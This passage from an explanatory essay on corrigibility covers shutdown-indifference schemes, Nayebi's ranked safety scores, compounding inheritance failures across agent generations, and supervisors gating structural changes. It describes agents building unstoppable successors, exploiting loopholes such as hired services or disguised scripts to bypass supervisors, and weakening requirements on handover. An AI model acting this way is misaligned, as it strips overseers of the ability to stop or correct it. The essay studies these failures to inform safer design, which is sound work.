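The agent builds machinery that cannot stop, because doing so earns it one more point whether or not anyone presses the button. A heavier penalty in the shutdown score would not change this, because the compensation would rise to cancel it. Soares and colleagues report that another version of indifference avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead to bad gambles.

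They trace the problem to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as it would without the button won't use any resources to keep its successors stoppable. An agent that must keep them stoppable no matter what may waste its resources checking them again and again. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give this safeguard.

Designers could add a separate penalty for building unstoppable agents, but Soares and colleagues consider this approach unsatisfactory. The agent would still have a reason to look for something that does the same work without counting as a new agent, such as a service hired from someone else. This objection is strongest for agents that are better than their designers at finding loopholes. Penalties might still restrain weaker agents, as fines did in the market experiment.

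### Agents that create agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) specifies how much an agent should sacrifice to remain correctable by replacing its single goal with five scores, ranked by priority. From highest to lowest, the scores are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a failure on any of the other four.

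It does not show that successors will remain correctable, because Nayebi assumes that every new agent inherits the five scores exactly. The main theorem concerns what happens when an agent has learned the scores imperfectly and plans imperfectly. Over T rounds, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

E × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

E depends on the size of the errors and on the gaps between the weights, and γ is how much the agent values each round compared with the one before. If γ is one third, the limit for ten rounds is 29,524 times E. To keep the limit below 1%, E must be less than about one in three million. The real failure rate could be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

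The proof also requires that the agent lose more from a safety failure than it could gain in later rounds. Nayebi states that suitable weights can achieve this if the discount factor γ is below one third. The sum of possible later gains appears to leave out the three largest weights, and including them lowers the limit to one eleventh. An agent that discounts the future so steeply would be little use for long projects. For higher values of γ, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards instead.

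Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the earlier version of the paper, but says in the 2026 workshop version that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### Ten generations

The theorem counts only the first agent's own failures, so it doesn't cover mistakes in passing on the scores. Suppose each new agent has a small, independent chance p of not inheriting the requirement to accept shutdown. If each agent creates one successor, the requirement survives ten generations with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. If each creates two, there are 2,046 new agents after ten generations, and all of them have to inherit it.

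| Chance of failure per new agent | At least one failure, one successor each | At least one failure, two successors each |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 40% | almost 100% |
| **1%** | 9.6% | almost 100% |
| **0.1%** | 1.0% | 87% |
| **0.01%** | 0.1% | 18.5% |

Failures may not be independent, because exact copies of an agent share its faults. The calculation applies better when each agent writes new instructions for the next, as an orchestrator does for its helpers. Agents in such teams have turned firm requirements into caveats after a single handover.

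A designer can stop errors from accumulating by having every new agent take its requirements from a protected master copy instead of from its parent. The tenth agent in a line then has the same chance of failure as the first. This works only if an agent that has failed cannot create successors without using the master copy.

Inspecting each new agent would also help, but Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Nayebi considers an agent that runs another program and breaks the rules only when that program finishes. An inspection program that worked on every such agent could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Engineers may still be able to verify simpler kinds of agents.

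Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is more feasible. He defines a safe agent as one with zero chance of breaking the rules within those steps. But the test in the proof estimates this chance from sample runs and passes any agent whose estimate is below 25%, so an agent with a 10% chance would usually pass. A stricter test needs more runs. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 ends in one. Even then, the agent may behave differently after the last step tested.

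### Can a supervisor refuse structural changes?

A designer might address this by letting the supervisor block structural changes, just as it can block the opening of a second order. Nayebi's model allows this, because creating an agent is an action that the first agent can submit to a person for approval. For the buyers, the only way to create C could be a tool that first registers C with the supervisor.

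With some rules, the supervisor doesn't have to refuse new buyers, because a single counter can limit orders from any number of them. The supervisor only has to block changes that would let buyers bypass the counter or interfere with it, so controlling spending is more robust than keeping a list of buyers.

When structural changes do need approval, the first problem is delay. If a person took two minutes to approve each of the 999 helpers in Martin's team, the approvals would take more than 33 hours, longer than the whole proof took. Delay can also make a fast system unstable. In Eslami and Yu's simulation, a total delay of about a quarter of a second uses up the entire stability margin. A system that has to respond quickly must therefore keep running safely in its old form while it waits for approval.

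Approving types of change in advance is faster. The supervisor could let agents create up to 50 helpers from a fixed design, much as Hyland and colleagues would limit what orchestrators may do. In effect, this turns a Level 4 or 5 system into a Level 3 system, which only chooses among ready-made options. The designer can analyse those options beforehand, but the system can't invent a structure the designer didn't think of. It may still need a minimum time between changes.

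The supervisor must also detect structural changes. A request to start a new agent is easy to identify, but A might instead write an ordinary-looking script that acts as a new buyer when another program runs it later. By the same reasoning as in Nayebi's proof, no program can determine for every script whether it will ever create an agent. A strict supervisor would therefore have to stop A from running any unapproved code, which would make A much less useful for work such as programming.

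Changes of goal are the hardest to block. A supervisor can refuse an edit to a file that contains an agent's instructions, but a language model's goal can also change after it reads a long series of messages, without any separate request for the supervisor to refuse. The supervisor can still refuse the actions that follow, such as a second order, as long as A can't alter the counter.
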